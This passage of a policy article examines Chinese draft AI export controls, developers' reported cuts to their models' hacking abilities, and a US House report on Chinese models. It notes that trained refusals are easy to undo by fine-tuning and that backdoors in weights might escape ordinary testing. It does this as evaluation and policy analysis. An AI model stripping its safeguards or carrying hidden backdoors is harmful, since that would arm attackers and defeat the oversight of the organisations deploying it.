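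The ministry has not explained publicly how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to a general coding model. Any model that writes good software can write some malicious software. If the ban covers only tools built for attacks, it will not apply to Kimi K3 and its successors. If it covers what a general model can do, Chinese developers may have to weaken their models before publishing them, regardless of what the rules on automatic licences allow.

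The consultation ran from 16 October to 15 November, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Until the final version takes effect, exporters must register each planned export of a listed technology and declare the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. Registration has not stopped releases so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media report of 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

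Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. The registrations fit this reading because they give the government a record of releases without preventing them.

### What Chinese developers have changed

On 17 November, Ding and Anderson reported that leading Chinese developers had begun to limit what their models can do for attackers. Outsiders can check some of these changes more easily than others.

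| Developer | Reported change | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights | The absence of an official download, but not the reason for it |
| Tencent | Reduced cyber functions in Hy4 before releasing it in November | No independent test reported |
| Moonshot AI | Reduced offensive abilities in Kimi K3.1 Pro | No independent test reported |
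| Z.ai | Reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights in August | The two-week delay; later tests found strong hacking abilities in the model |

Ding and Anderson connect these moves to signals from the Chinese government, including the October draft. The draft can't explain Z.ai's review, which took place two months earlier, but the ministry's reported talks with the company in July might. Alibaba may also have commercial reasons, because it can charge for a model that nobody else can host.

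The claims about Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro need testing because "reduced" could describe very different changes. A trained refusal would be easy to undo, while filtering the training data would probably last longer, if it works for hacking at all. The developers are also said to have improved the models' defensive skills, which draw on much of the same knowledge as hacking.

An outside laboratory with access to the weights could settle much of this by fine-tuning each new model for hacking and comparing it with Kimi K3 on the same cyber range. If a model quickly caught up, its developer had only hidden the ability. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called removing offensive material from training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but said no method could eliminate the risk.

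An attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro unhelpful can keep using GLM-5.3. A successful reduction would help later, as closed models improved and defenders used them to fix more flaws while the best open model for hacking got no better than it was in August 2026. One developer that didn't take part could end this benefit by publishing a stronger model.

### Countries that build on other people's weights

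CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers what the Chinese draft means for AI sovereignty and describes it as a potential shift in Beijing's approach after years of embracing open models. Such a shift would matter to many governments. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* summarises an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how they are doing so. Of these 40, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both, so 23 depend at least partly on weights from elsewhere.

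These countries can keep the models they have, because Chinese export controls cannot disable a downloaded copy. The American letter in June, by contrast, made Fable 5 unavailable abroad for almost three weeks. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron told other leaders that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage both the economies that rely on American AI and the companies that sell it.

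A government with an old model would still miss the improvements and corrections in later versions, and its own developers might lack the computing power to reproduce them. A hospital system that translates patient records may work well for years on the same weights, but a national cybersecurity centre needs a recent model because attackers will have one.

American restrictions would probably make other countries more dependent on China as long as Chinese developers keep releasing open models. An article on Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build leading models from scratch, and that ending American open releases would push them towards Chinese ones. If China also restricted its releases, these organisations would have to rely on smaller suppliers, such as France's Mistral AI and the Swiss Apertus project, or pay for closed models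 that another government can switch off.

### The House report and a pending bill

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Besides DoorDash, the committees questioned Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Uren notes that access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, though the report doesn't compare the costs of self-hosting.

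The report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak reports that they include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and banning the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The government had already barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, under an order made public in October.

A government can enforce a ban like this because it controls its own purchases, but agencies may not know which models are in the products they buy. A contractor could use Cursor without realising that its model was built from Kimi K2.5, so the rule would have to state whether it covers such derivatives. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

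The evidence for a security threat is weaker than the recommendations suggest. The report warns that the risks are growing and that ordinary security tests might not detect them. Uren objects that this applies to any AI system, wherever it comes from. A hidden backdoor in a model's weights is possible and would be serious in a power station, so caution is justified there even without a known case. That possibility gives less reason to keep Chinese models out of routine office work, where an agency can limit what the agent can access.

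These restrictions address the harm a Chinese model might do to the organisation using it, and American dependence on Chinese suppliers. None of them would hinder an attacker, who can use the models without a federal contract.

The committees also proposed a "national American open-weight initiative", with public computing power, shared testing facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren thinks an American alternative would be more useful than further obstacles to Chinese models, because companies will keep choosing the cheaper product if it is good enough.

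The Open-Source AI Leadership Act has a similar aim. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Congress advanced it on 1 September, but it is still at an early stage and is not law. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, names Representative Gabe Evans as the sponsor and objects to a double standard, because the required warnings would cover only models from foreign adversaries. The objection has some merit, because a company choosing a model needs the same information about an American one, including how it behaves after somebody removes its refusals.

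An American model with the same abilities as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to a criminal. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, therefore wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. To get such models, the Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI companies an exemption from competition law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one had passed an independent risk evaluation. The Institute acknowledges that these models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, and that the range between the two may be narrow.
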